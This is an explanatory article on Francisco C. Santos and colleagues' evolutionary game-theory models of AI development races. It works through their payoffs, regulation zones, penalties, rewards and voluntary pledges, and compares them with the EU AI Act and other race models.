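# Francisco C. Santos on game-theoretic models of AI development races

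## Who Francisco C. Santos is and how evolutionary game theory works

Francisco C. Santos is a computer scientist at Instituto Superior Técnico, the engineering school of the University of Lisbon. He studies how cooperation arises among people, animals and machines that could each gain by cheating. Since 2019 he has worked with The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Tom Lenaerts on mathematical models of a race to develop artificial intelligence. Each competitor in these models chooses between slow, safe work and fast, unsafe work, and the team asks when a regulator should intervene and when intervening would do harm. The models use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population whose members imitate whoever is doing well.

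Santos received his doctorate from the Université Libre de Bruxelles in 2007 and stayed on in its Machine Learning Group, where Lenaerts also works. He then moved to NOVA University Lisbon, Pereira's university, and in 2012 to Instituto Superior Técnico, according to the *Biografia* that Portugal's public science foundation, FCT, published while he was its vice-president. He held that post from 2022 to 2025. He is now a full professor at Técnico and vice-rector of the University of Lisbon, according to his Técnico staff page, *Francisco Correia dos Santos*.

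The race models build on his earlier work on networks and social norms. With Jorge Pacheco and Lenaerts, he studied what happens to cooperation when a few individuals have very many contacts and most have few, as on the web or among friends. Instituto Superior Técnico's *short bio* notes that Google later picked a paper of theirs as one of ten classics of 2006 in game theory and decision science. His work on social norms concerns the rules by which people judge one another's conduct and assign good and bad reputations. He co-wrote a 2018 *Nature* article on that subject with Fernando P. Santos, his former doctoral student, who is now in Amsterdam.

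### What he has said himself, and what the team has said

Little is on record from Santos alone about the risks of AI or its regulation. The fullest statement is a Portuguese interview with José Maria Pimentel in *#65 Francisco C. Santos*, a July 2019 episode of the podcast 45°. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) first set out the race model that same month, but the race does not come up in the interview.

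Santos told Pimentel that AI companies gain market power because a company's return on AI grows more than proportionally with its data. A firm with slightly more data than another therefore pulls far ahead, which naturally leads to a monopoly. He called this something "important to understand and control", but did not say who should control it or how.

He was also uneasy about recommendation algorithms. An algorithm that keeps introducing people to others who share their politics changes how the social network grows, separating people into groups. He thought this could polarise their choices and was clearly bad for cooperation. He expected people to share their social world with artificial agents soon, and asked what character a programmer should give such an agent to make the humans around it more cooperative. He said pure kindness fails because others learn to exploit it. He also mentioned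 his own experiment on people who delegate their decisions to a program.

His remarks on institutions come closest to regulation. He said that rewarding good conduct and punishing bad conduct produce completely different social dynamics, and he wanted to know how institutions could combine the best of both. He also held that local institutions sustain cooperation more easily than a global one, which costs more to maintain and is harder to trust. When Pimentel suggested giving a bad reputation to drivers who block a junction, Santos answered that this way "we end up in China". He was discussing cooperation in general, and his examples included climate change and Portuguese village associations. A reader can apply these points to AI, but Santos did not do so in the interview.

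His views on the race therefore have to come from joint papers, which do not show who holds which view. Instituto Superior Técnico's *publications* list shows Han as first author of the papers on the basic model, on penalties and rewards, and on voluntary pledges, and Theodor Cimpeanu as first author of the one on networks of competitors. Han and Lenaerts are the corresponding authors of the 2019 paper. An earlier research agenda on what its title calls the "AI bidding war" has only Han, Pereira and Lenaerts as authors, and the same three had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology. This suggests that the other three began the project and Santos joined it. However, the statement of contributions in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) lists Santos and all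 four of his co-authors as having designed the research and written the text, so the arguments are best credited to the team.

### Why the team built a model

In 2019, Han and colleagues saw no easy way to get data on how developers behave that would show whether competition makes them careless about AI. They also appealed to the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. It holds that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until it is well developed and widely used, when it is hard to change. A regulator who waits for good evidence may therefore act too late. A model at least lets researchers ask what would follow if the risks were high or low, or if the race were nearly over.

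*To Regulate or Not*, the version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, adds a third reason. According to what sociologists call the Thomas theorem, a situation that people believe to be real has real consequences. Suppose a company wrongly thinks that its rivals are skipping safety tests to get ahead. If it skips its own tests in response, the rivals now have a real reason to worry. So the team could study a race without first proving that one was under way. The team also didn't need to believe that human-level AI was close. The 2019 paper was rather dismissive of such talk, and the race it models is for supremacy in any one domain.

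Strict rules can also stifle useful inventions and burden start-ups more than large companies, as Han (2022) points out in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, an overview of his group's work. Leaving everything to the market is not adequate either. Han argues that before choosing between the two, one needs to understand how the competition works and how rules would change it.

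That is a reasonable case for a model, but the shortage of data that makes a model attractive also makes it hard to check. In the 45° interview, Santos compared models to maps, which are useful even though they leave most things out. He defended these omissions by saying that individuals are complicated but their peculiarities tend to cancel out in a large group. Epidemiologists can estimate how long a new disease would take to travel from Beijing to Lisbon without knowing who takes the bus. This works well for millions of travellers but is less reassuring for AI, where only a handful of companies build the most capable systems and the peculiarities of one of them could decide the outcome.

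### How a strategy spreads

Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its classical form, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid out in 1944, concerns what a rational player would do. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price extended the mathematics to contests between animals, to study which behaviour would spread. An animal with a successful strategy leaves more offspring. Among people and firms, successful strategies can spread by imitation instead. Santos told Pimentel that behaviour need not pass through genes, because language lets people understand and copy one another, and that the two processes are formally very similar.

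The calculation in the race papers begins with a population of Z teams, usually 100. Each team has a strategy, for instance to work safely in every round or unsafely in every round. Teams race against one another in pairs, and a team's payoff is its average over the rivals it might meet. If k of the Z teams are safe, a safe team has k − 1 safe rivals and Z − k unsafe ones, so it earns

P(safe) = [(k − 1) × (payoff against a safe team) + (Z − k) × (payoff against an unsafe team)] / (Z − 1).

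An unsafe team has k safe rivals and Z − k − 1 unsafe ones, and the formula changes accordingly. A strategy's payoff therefore depends on how many others use it. For example, neglecting safety might bring a high payoff when most rivals are safe but a low one when most are unsafe.

Next comes imitation. One team compares its payoff with that of another and copies the other's strategy with probability

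1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other team's payoff minus its own. The number β, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs count. Take β = 0.1, the value in most of the team's examples, and a rival that earns 10 more. The exponent is then −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of imitation is 1/1.37, or 0.73. The team may also copy a rival that earns 10 less, with probability 0.27. With β = 0 payoffs make no difference and every comparison is a coin toss, while with β = 1 a gap of 10 makes imitation all but certain. The errors are deliberate. They allow a worse strategy to gain ground by luck, much as a firm might copy a competitor whose success it has misread.

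Imitation alone would sooner or later leave every team with the same strategy, and then there would be nothing new to copy. The model therefore lets a team occasionally switch to a random strategy. Han and colleagues assume that such switches are very rare, so that a newcomer's strategy either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next switch happens. This is a convenience, since it means that at most two strategies are ever present together. It also reduces the problem to one question for each pair of strategies: how likely is a lone newcomer to take over? Write D(j) for the newcomer strategy's lead in payoff when j teams have adopted it. The probability of a takeover is

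1 / (1 + the sum, for i from 1 to Z − 1, of e^(−β × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(i)])).

If payoffs do not matter (β = 0), every term in the sum equals 1 and the probability is 1/Z, or 1% in a population of 100. A strategy that falls behind while it is still rare has a much lower probability, even if it would do well once it was common.

These takeover probabilities determine how the population moves between all-safe and all-unsafe over a very long time, and so the share of time it spends in each state. The frequency of unsafe behaviour reported in the papers is the share of time spent in the all-unsafe state. It is a long-run average over a process that isn't tied to calendar time, so it cannot be used to forecast a given year.

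An invented set of payoffs, much simpler than those of the race, shows how the pieces fit together.

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team earns | 3 | 0 |
| An unsafe team earns | 2.5 | 1 |

When all the teams here work the same way, none can gain by switching alone. A lone unsafe team among safe ones earns 2.5 while the rest earn about 3, and a lone safe team among unsafe ones earns nothing while the rest earn 1. Safe work earns more only when more than 68 of the 100 teams are already doing it. It therefore has to spread from one team to that many by luck, whereas unsafe work needs luck only until 32 teams have adopted it. With β = 0.1, unsafe work spreads from one team to an entire safe population about 0.8% of the time, and safe work spreads from one team to an entire unsafe population about 0.06% of the time. A switch from all safe to all unsafe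 is thus about fifteen times as likely as the reverse, so the population spends about 94% of its time with everyone working unsafely.

This advantage is called risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant over a rival if it is more likely to take over a population of that rival than the reverse. In large populations, for any strength of selection, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the higher sum of what it earns against itself and what it earns against the other. In the table, safe work gets 3 + 0 = 3 and unsafe work gets 2.5 + 1 = 3.5, so unsafe work is risk-dominant. The team uses this test to predict what competitors will end up doing.

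Santos's team judges that outcome by social welfare, which in these models means the average payoff of the racing teams. In the example, welfare is 3 when everyone is safe and 1 when everyone is unsafe, so the state in which the population spends nearly all its time is worse for all its members. The team sees a case for regulation where the likely outcome conflicts with social welfare. In the table, a regulator would have to push the racing teams towards safety.

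Han and colleagues write that AI should benefit at least developers and interested users, but the sum they compare as "social welfare" includes only the developers' payoffs. It leaves out customers, workers and bystanders, so an accident that injured thousands of people but cost its developer nothing would not change it. A finding that unsafe work raises social welfare therefore means that it raises the developers' average earnings.

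## The race model and when it calls for regulation

In the model that Han and colleagues published in 2020, two teams race for supremacy in some domain of AI. In each round, they share a market income of b from selling unfinished versions of their technology. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize, B. A team that works safely needs W rounds to finish and bears a cost of c in each. Unsafe work avoids that cost and goes s times as fast, so an unsafe team needs only W/s rounds.

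A team that is unsafe throughout has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained, and a team that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk. In each round there is also a probability p_fo that someone discovers the unsafe work. The team's product then goes unused and the team earns nothing in that round, but it keeps its place in the race.

A team can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team works safely in the first round, then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues included this strategy because a company that would rather be careful may still cut corners to avoid falling behind. Similar strategies are known to sustain cooperation in other repeated games.

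### A short race, worked through

Suppose that W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and p_fo = 0.5. The teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, except that a team whose rival is found out gets the whole market for that round. The average market income per round, after any safety cost, is then:

- safe team against a safe team: b/2 − c = 1
- safe team against an unsafe team: p_fo × b + (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) − c = 1.8
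- unsafe team against a safe team: (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) = 1.2
- unsafe team against an unsafe team: (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 = 1.5

The prize is much bigger. Two safe teams finish together and get 5,000 each, which is 50 per round over 100 rounds. Two unsafe teams also get 5,000 each, but they finish in about 67 rounds, so this comes to 75 per round. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the full 10,000, or 150 per round, and the safe team gets none of it. Multiplying the unsafe teams' earnings by 1 − p_r, the chance of avoiding a setback, gives the full payoffs per round:

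| Setback risk (p_r) | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one | Safe team against an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 61.2 | 121.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 30.6 | 60.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 1.8 |

At a setback risk of 0.6, a team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. It earns 60.5 instead of 51 against a safe rival, and 30.6 instead of 1.8 against an unsafe one. Unsafe work therefore spreads until every team earns 30.6, although each would earn 51 if all were safe. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe work also spreads, but the teams are better off than if all were safe.

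At 0.9, safe work usually wins out, even though a lone safe team in an unsafe population would earn only 1.8 while the others earned about 7.7. Safe teams start to earn more than unsafe ones once 16 of the 100 teams work safely. Safe work therefore needs some luck to get started, but much less than unsafe work would need to take over a safe population.

Conditional safety helps little in this race. Against an unsafe rival, a conditionally safe team falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it misses the prize and earns about 1.5 per round. Detection hardly matters either, because a detected team loses only that round's market income and can still win the prize. Even if unsafe work were detected in every round, an unsafe team facing a safe one at a setback risk of 0.6 would earn 60 instead of 60.5.

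### The thresholds and the three zones

In a short race the prize is so large that one can ignore the market income and the safety cost. Two safe teams then earn B/(2W) each per round, and two unsafe teams earn (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). The safe pair does better when 1 > (1 − p_r) × s, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The sums that decide risk dominance show which strategy spreads. Safe work earns B/(2W) against itself and nothing from the prize against an unsafe rival. Unsafe work earns (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W) against itself and twice that against a safe rival, three times the first amount in all. Safe work is therefore risk-dominant when

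p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The compliance zone lies above 0.78, where teams tend towards safety and are better off for it. The dilemma zone lies between 0.33 and 0.78, where teams tend towards unsafe work and are worse off for it. The innovation zone lies below 0.33, where unsafe work spreads and raises teams' earnings.

Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in the dilemma zone. Making teams work safely would change little in the compliance zone and would be over-regulation in the innovation zone. They acknowledge that some encouragement could help in both these zones if teams are slow to notice which strategy benefits them most.

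More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. Among N teams, a safe team gets 1/N of the prize if all the others are also safe, and nothing otherwise. A single unsafe team takes the whole prize, two unsafe teams take half each, and so on. Adding up these cases replaces the 3 in the upper threshold with N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For five teams that is about 11.4, which raises the threshold from 0.78 to 0.94. The lower threshold stays at 0.33, because the teams split the prize equally whether all of them are safe or all unsafe. With five teams, the dilemma zone covers most of the range, and teams choose safety only when being unsafe is nearly certain to ruin them.

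### The long race

If the race instead takes a million rounds, the prize is worth a hundredth of a unit per round, so teams care about their market income and speed matters much less. Detection matters far more, because an unsafe team that is caught loses the income that teams are now competing for, and its rival gets the market. With p_fo = 0.5, a safe team earns 1.8 against an unsafe team and 1 against another safe team.

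This can produce the opposite dilemma, in which teams end up more careful than is good for their joint earnings. At a setback risk of 0.2, two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 each, while two safe teams earn only 1 each. Yet safe work is risk-dominant, because its earnings against a safe rival and an unsafe one add up to 2.8 (1 + 1.8), compared with 2.16 (0.96 + 1.2) for unsafe work. Han and colleagues conclude that a policymaker should promote risk-taking here, for instance by monitoring less. If detection fell from 0.5 to 0.1, unsafe work would take over and the teams would earn about 1.6 each.

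The threshold above which safety is better for the teams in a long race is

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c) / [b × (1 − p_fo²)].

In the example it happens to be 0.33 again. Stricter detection lowers it, and once p_fo passes about 0.71, two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones at any setback risk. But this is only because unsafe work becomes less profitable, as the safe teams still earn 1. Han and colleagues also considered a lasting penalty, where a team caught working unsafely loses its market income for many rounds. In a long race this has the same effect as detecting unsafe work every time, but in a short race it changes nothing.

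Part of this opposite dilemma depends on a questionable assumption about conditionally safe teams. Against an unsafe rival, these teams work unsafely from the second round on, but the payoff table in the January 2020 preprint gives them no risk of a setback. When detection is weak, they can hold out against unsafe teams at moderate risk only because of this exemption. At p_fo = 0.1, conditional safety is risk-dominant over unsafe work once the setback risk reaches about 0.25, but safety benefits the teams only once it reaches about 0.49. If conditionally safe teams ran the same risk as other teams working unsafely, the two thresholds would coincide and the dilemma between those strategies would disappear. The dilemma in the p_fo = 0.5 example would remain, because there even teams that are always safe can hold out against unsafe ones.

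Extra competitors can also make safety unaffordable in a long race. If five safe teams shared a market income of 4, each would get 0.8 and pay 1 for safety, losing money every round. Han and colleagues used a market income of 6 in their five-team example, which gives each safe team 1.2, enough to cover that cost.

### Objections to the welfare comparison

The most serious problem is that the model's social welfare counts only the teams. In the long race, less monitoring raises this measure because companies sell more products that they have not properly checked, whatever happens to the people who use them. The model may be a fair guide to when competition hurts the competitors, but that is a weak basis for telling a regulator to encourage risk.

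Han and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argued that the threat is greater for whoever creates the technology, and they tested a version in which an unsafe team's setback also costs its safe rival some or all of its income, though this version still leaves out customers and bystanders. In the short race the change made almost no difference, because a losing safe team has little income to lose. In the long race it made unsafe work more common, because safe teams no longer escaped the damage, and Han and colleagues counted this result as an improvement in social welfare.

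The shared-risk version also assumes that one unsafe team's setback does not affect the other. If either team's setback instead ruined both, and the setbacks were independent, then at a risk of 0.2 both teams would escape with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two unsafe teams in the short race would earn about 49 each instead of 61.2, which is less than the 51 they would get from working safely. The short race would then move from the innovation zone into the dilemma zone, even without counting harm to bystanders.

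The innovation zone of the short race also depends on averaging earnings over rounds, which Han and colleagues do because they measure a strategy's success by its average payoff. Over the whole race, two safe teams earn 5,100 each. Two unsafe teams divide the same prize sooner, so they would also earn 5,100 each if they faced no setback risk, and at a risk of 0.2 they earn 4,080. Judged by total earnings, unsafe work by everyone is never better for the teams in this example, and the innovation zone disappears.

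Averages per round make sense if a team that finishes early can go straight into another race worth just as much, or if having the technology sooner is valuable in itself, as it can be with a cancer treatment. But the model doesn't include people who would benefit from earlier access, and the size of the prize doesn't depend on when a team wins it. Using per-round averages can also justify a lot of risk. If unsafe work were three times as fast as safe work, the lower threshold would be 0.67, so a 60% chance of losing everything would fall within the innovation zone.

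An earlier race model has no such zone. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that appeared in a journal in 2016, each team chooses a level of safety once, from none to complete. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Because finishing sooner has no value in itself, the teams can never gain as a group by all being less safe.

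Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that teams reason their way to an equilibrium, whereas Han and colleagues assumed that teams imitate one another. Armstrong and colleagues examined how much teams dislike losing to each other and what they know about each other's capabilities. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. The two models mostly agree on the effect of the number of competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know nothing about capabilities, mind a rival's success as much as a disaster, and differ in capability by at most the full range of safety levels, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

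Han and colleagues present their model as a baseline that assumes teams have equal resources, only cutting corners makes a team faster, and safe work never leads to an accident. All three assumptions matter for regulation. A rich laboratory may be both faster and safer than a poor one, and a careful team can still release something dangerous, so getting everyone to follow the rules would not remove the risk. Han and colleagues also point out that exposed misconduct could damage public trust and so lengthen the race, and that a goal such as human-level AI might require winning several races of different lengths.

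### The advice to Brussels and the EU AI Act

In February 2020, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for regulating AI in Europe and proposed strict rules for high-risk applications. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an application would count as high-risk only if it was in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its intended use was likely to cause significant risks. In their journal article, Han and colleagues advised that the scope of regulation should depend on the timescale of the race as well as on risk. The same four researchers, including Santos, wrote in a conference poster that both factors determine which regulatory action would benefit society most (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

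In a simpler version for The Conversation, Santos's co-authors recommended regulating "AI sprints" first. They described "AI marathons" as less urgent and warned that regulation could stop them from reaching their potential. The article leaves out an important condition from the 2020 model, that a short race needs regulation only if it falls in the dilemma zone. Over-regulation can also lower the teams' payoffs more in a short race than in a long one. At a setback risk of 0.2, enforcing safety in the short race above would lower each team's payoff by about 10 units per round. In the long race, keeping everyone safe lowers it by 0.2.

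Han and colleagues say a regulator needs to know only whether supremacy will come early or late, not exactly when. But in a short race the regulator also needs to know the setback risk and how much speed a team gains by being unsafe, which may be harder to estimate than the length of the race.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not use the length of a race to decide what to regulate. Under *Article 6* in the European Commission's text, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law. It is also high-risk if its use appears on a list in the Act, unless it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 7* sets the criteria for adding uses to the list, including how severe the possible harm is, whether people can opt out and whether the outcome is reversible. The criteria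 also include the system's likely benefits, which partly addresses the team's worry about over-regulation, but none concerns how soon a competitor could dominate a field.

The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, come a little closer. *Article 51* in the European Commission's text singles out models with "high impact capabilities", and its second paragraph presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can change that figure as technology develops. This threshold probably covers companies in some of the fastest races, but it measures a model's size, not how close any company is to winning.

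The EU was not obviously wrong to ignore timescale. The Act is mainly about harm to the public, and the case for regulating long races lightly comes from the 2020 model, which leaves such harm out. A longer race could still matter for other reasons, such as giving regulators more time to learn, but the model does not include such learning.

The law has dealt with timing in another way. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The European Commission had proposed tying the start of these rules to the availability of technical standards and other support, so the delay concerned companies' ability to comply.

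The Act also largely misses what developers do before release. Its rules for general-purpose models exclude those in research, development or prototyping that are not yet on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In the 2020 model, teams sell products in every round, so a regulator always has something to inspect. If a laboratory kept its models private until it had won the race, regulators would have much less to inspect under these rules.

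## Penalties, rewards, voluntary pledges and networks of competitors

In the dilemma zone, teams cut corners although all would earn more by working safely. Santos and his co-authors went on to study ways to prevent this. Teams could penalise or reward each other or sign binding pledges, or a regulator could focus on the competitors with the most rivals.

The papers on penalties and pledges deal only with short races and leave out detection. In the short race from the previous section, where W = 100 and s = 1.5, two safe teams still earn 51 each per round. Two unsafe teams earn 77 × (1 − p_r) each. An unsafe team racing a safe one earns 152.4 × (1 − p_r), while the safe team earns 0.6.

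### Penalising unsafe rivals

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) let safe teams punish unsafe rivals. A team that punishes a rival slows it down from the next round on, but also loses some of its own speed. In practice, the team might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to collaborate with it.

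If the penalty slows both teams by the same amount, and that amount is at least s, the full speed of an unsafe team, neither team ever finishes. Averaged over an endless race, the unsafe team earns nothing and the punishing team loses its safety cost of 1 per round. At a setback risk of 0.6, punishing is then risk-dominant, because its payoffs sum to 51 − 1 = 50, compared with 30.8 + 0 = 30.8 for unsafe teams. Without the penalty, unsafe play would be risk-dominant, with a sum of 91.8 compared with 51.6 for safe teams.

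The penalty works because an unsafe team no longer gains anything by racing a safe one. The outcome then depends only on whether two safe teams earn more than two unsafe ones, which is also the test of what is better for the teams. Punishing teams are therefore risk-dominant whenever p_r exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 0.33 here, which covers the whole dilemma zone. Below 0.33 unsafe work still wins, so a mutual halt doesn't cause over-regulation. The measure is drastic, though, because a safe team has a speed of only 1 and would have to undo its own progress to give up 1.5.

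If both sides lose some smaller amount of speed, x, the unsafe team still wins, but later. The race takes r = (W − x)/(s − x) rounds, and punishing teams are risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

| Speed each side loses | Rounds until the unsafe team wins | Setback risk above which punishing teams are risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | 986 | 0.41 |
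| 1.5 or more | never | 0.33 |

These weaker penalties work only because the model averages earnings over rounds. The unsafe team still wins the full 10,000, but its average falls because the race lasts longer. A company that cared about its total winnings would have little reason to change its behaviour.

Safe teams that never punish also weaken the scheme. When every team is safe, they earn as much as the punishing teams and can replace them by chance. Unsafe teams can then take over because no one punishes them, until punishing teams return and the cycle starts again.

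Over-regulation occurs when punishing slows the punisher a little and its target a lot. Suppose it reduces the punishing team's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the unsafe team's by 1, to 0.5. The punishing team then wins the race in about 142 rounds and earns about 70 per round from the prize. Counting only the prize, it earns 50 against its own kind and 70 against an unsafe team, a sum of 120, while the sum for unsafe teams is at most 75 even with no setback risk. Punishing teams can therefore take over an unsafe population well inside the innovation zone. At a risk of 0.2, each team would earn 51 after the takeover instead of 61.6.

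### Rewarding safe rivals

Han and colleagues also let a safe team speed up a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. If the helper gives up x of its own speed and the rival gains y, two helpers both move at 1 + y − x. They are risk-dominant over unsafe teams when

p_r > 1 − (1 + y − x)/(3s).

A reward is therefore useful only if the rival gains more speed than the helper loses. In one of the paper's examples, the helper gives up 1.5 units of speed and the rival gains 3, which lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44. But this help makes an ordinary safe team four times as fast, which is a lot to expect from shared knowledge or staff.

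Helpers are also easy to exploit. A safe team that accepts help and gives none moves at speed 4 and takes the whole prize, while the helper gets only its market income. Helpers therefore stay rare, but they do some good because they can displace unsafe teams before ordinary safe teams displace the helpers. In the innovation zone, the same weakness prevents over-regulation, because ordinary safe teams replace the helpers and unsafe teams then replace the safe ones.

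It is less clear that this outcome is desirable. With the reward above, even in the innovation zone, two teams that help each other would each earn about 126 per round with no risk of a setback, while two unsafe teams earn 77 at best. Unsafe work is the best outcome there only if the alternative is safe work at the ordinary slow speed.

In the dilemma zone, penalties generally reduced unsafe work at least as well as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they were costly to give but brought the recipient much more than they cost. When Han and colleagues allowed both, the results resembled those with penalties alone. They recommend rewards while a technology's risk is unknown, and penalties when high risk is clear early, as it may be with new aircraft or medical products.

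*Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) presents a later model that supports combining rewards and penalties, though only indirectly, because its companies aren't racing for a prize. The model covers AI companies, their users and a government regulator. When rewards and penalties were both weak, cooperation failed from all 64 starting points the researchers tried. The best outcome, in which companies produced accurate information, required a balance between the two.

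### Pledges that only bind those who sign

A regulator who wants to penalise unsafe work only in the dilemma zone has to know the setback risk and the speed advantage. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues looked for a scheme that would work without this knowledge in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Before a race, two teams can agree to work safely throughout, and the agreement holds only if both sign. A team that signs and then works unsafely is slowed down as a penalty, but a team that declines to sign is not penalised.

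The population contains five kinds of team:

- Punishing signers keep their word and penalise a partner who doesn't.
- Ordinary signers keep their word but leave the punishing to others.
- Cheats sign and then work unsafely.
- Open risk-takers decline to sign and work unsafely.
- Careful decliners don't sign but work safely anyway.

Honest signers, whether or not they punish, work unsafely against a rival that won't sign, so the scheme does not suppress useful risk-taking. When a punishing signer meets an open risk-taker, they have no agreement, so both work unsafely and each earns 77 × (1 − p_r), the same as when two open risk-takers meet. Two honest signers work safely and earn 51 each, ignoring the small cost of signing.

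Signing is therefore the better choice when 51 is more than 77 × (1 − p_r), which happens once the setback risk passes about 0.34. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe pairs earn 61.6, so open risk-taking spreads unpunished. At 0.6 they earn 30.8, and signing spreads instead. Nobody has to measure the risk in advance, as long as teams can see who is doing well and copy them.

The penalty is still necessary to deal with cheats. If it slows the punisher by 0.3 and the cheat by 1, the cheat loses the race. If it slows both by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat eventually wins, and some cheats survive. Even then, pledges led to less unsafe work than punishment alone across much of the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation could penalize the cheat with less burden on the punisher.

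They found similar results when an outside body, such as the European Union or the United Nations, does the punishing. A penalty of 1 again makes the cheater lose. A penalty of 0.5 only cancels the cheater's speed advantage, so the cheater ties with the partner it deceived, and the scheme is less effective in the dilemma zone. The model leaves out what enforcement would cost the institution.

### What the pledges depend on

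In a policy summary, *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, Han, Santos and colleagues recommend letting companies opt out of such agreements "without repercussion". In the model, however, opting out has one, because honest signers respond by working unsafely themselves. If they stayed safe, an open risk-taker would take the whole prize from them, and the setback risk would again have to exceed about 0.78 for safety to become risk-dominant.

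A careful company might well stay safe even if a competitor declined to sign. Han and colleagues report similar results for a variant in which signers stay safe without an agreement, but according to the captions in their appendix, punishing signers still retaliate in that variant, so it doesn't remove the problem. With more than two competitors, it is also unclear whether one refusal should release everyone else from their pledge. Han and colleagues left agreements among larger groups to future work.

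The scheme also assumes that teams notice every broken pledge by the next round, which would be hard because laboratories do much of their work in private. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary contracts could enforce the agreements, whereas the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to promise society a share of exceptional profits, would need a much more elaborate legal framework. But a contract doesn't help much if neither side can tell whether the other is complying.

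The most serious weakness of voluntary pledges is that teams decline to sign whenever unsafe work benefits them more as a group than safe work, even if the public bears the risk.

Actual pledges by AI companies have mostly lacked the penalty too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) examines the commitments that leading labs made at the White House in 2023 and at a later summit in Seoul. The labs chose which risks to cover, judged their own compliance, and didn't have to justify their decisions to any outside body. Without a penalty, a cheat in the pledge model would earn as much from an honest partner as an unsafe team earns from a safe one in the original race, so the dilemma would return.

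The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, has the same gap. It is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast laboratories develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a different kind of race model and concludes that the accord will not slow the race and that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either. If the accord's audits made safety research more productive, laboratories would respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which would cancel 26–34% of the gain. The model does not assess how well the audits would work.

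Progress in safety research may not be enough to end a race either. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose a speed between a complete pause and a full race, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, they may pause together until safety catches up. But racing remains an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. This supports the view of Santos's team that firms need some way to make their restraint depend on each other's.

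### Competitors with unequal numbers of rivals

So far, every team has been equally likely to race every other. But some real companies compete in many markets and others in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the teams on a network, where each team races and copies only its neighbours. A team's success is the sum of its earnings from these races. Cimpeanu, Santos and their colleagues included only teams that are always safe or always unsafe, and set the intensity of selection at β = 1, so teams nearly always copy a more successful neighbour.

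They first tried a grid of 1,024 teams, with either four or eight neighbours each. Both versions changed very little. They then simulated "scale-free" networks of 1,000 teams, in which the average team has about four links but a few hubs have very many. In one type of network, new teams tend to link to teams that already have many links. In the other, each new team links to two teams that are already linked, which produces many groups of three teams that all compete with one another.

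In short races, both types of scale-free network made safe work common over a wider range of setback risks, and the type with many triangles widened the range most. The improvement was greatest at the upper end of the dilemma zone, at risks such as 0.65 and 0.78. Near the lower end, unequal links didn't help, and regulation would still be necessary.

The payoff table for the short race may explain why hubs make a difference. At a setback risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 40 × 60.5 = 2,420. Once the neighbours copy it, its earnings fall to 40 × 30.6 = 1,224. A safe hub whose neighbours have copied it earns 40 × 51 = 2,040. Because neighbours copy a hub whatever it does, safe hubs end up earning more than unsafe ones.

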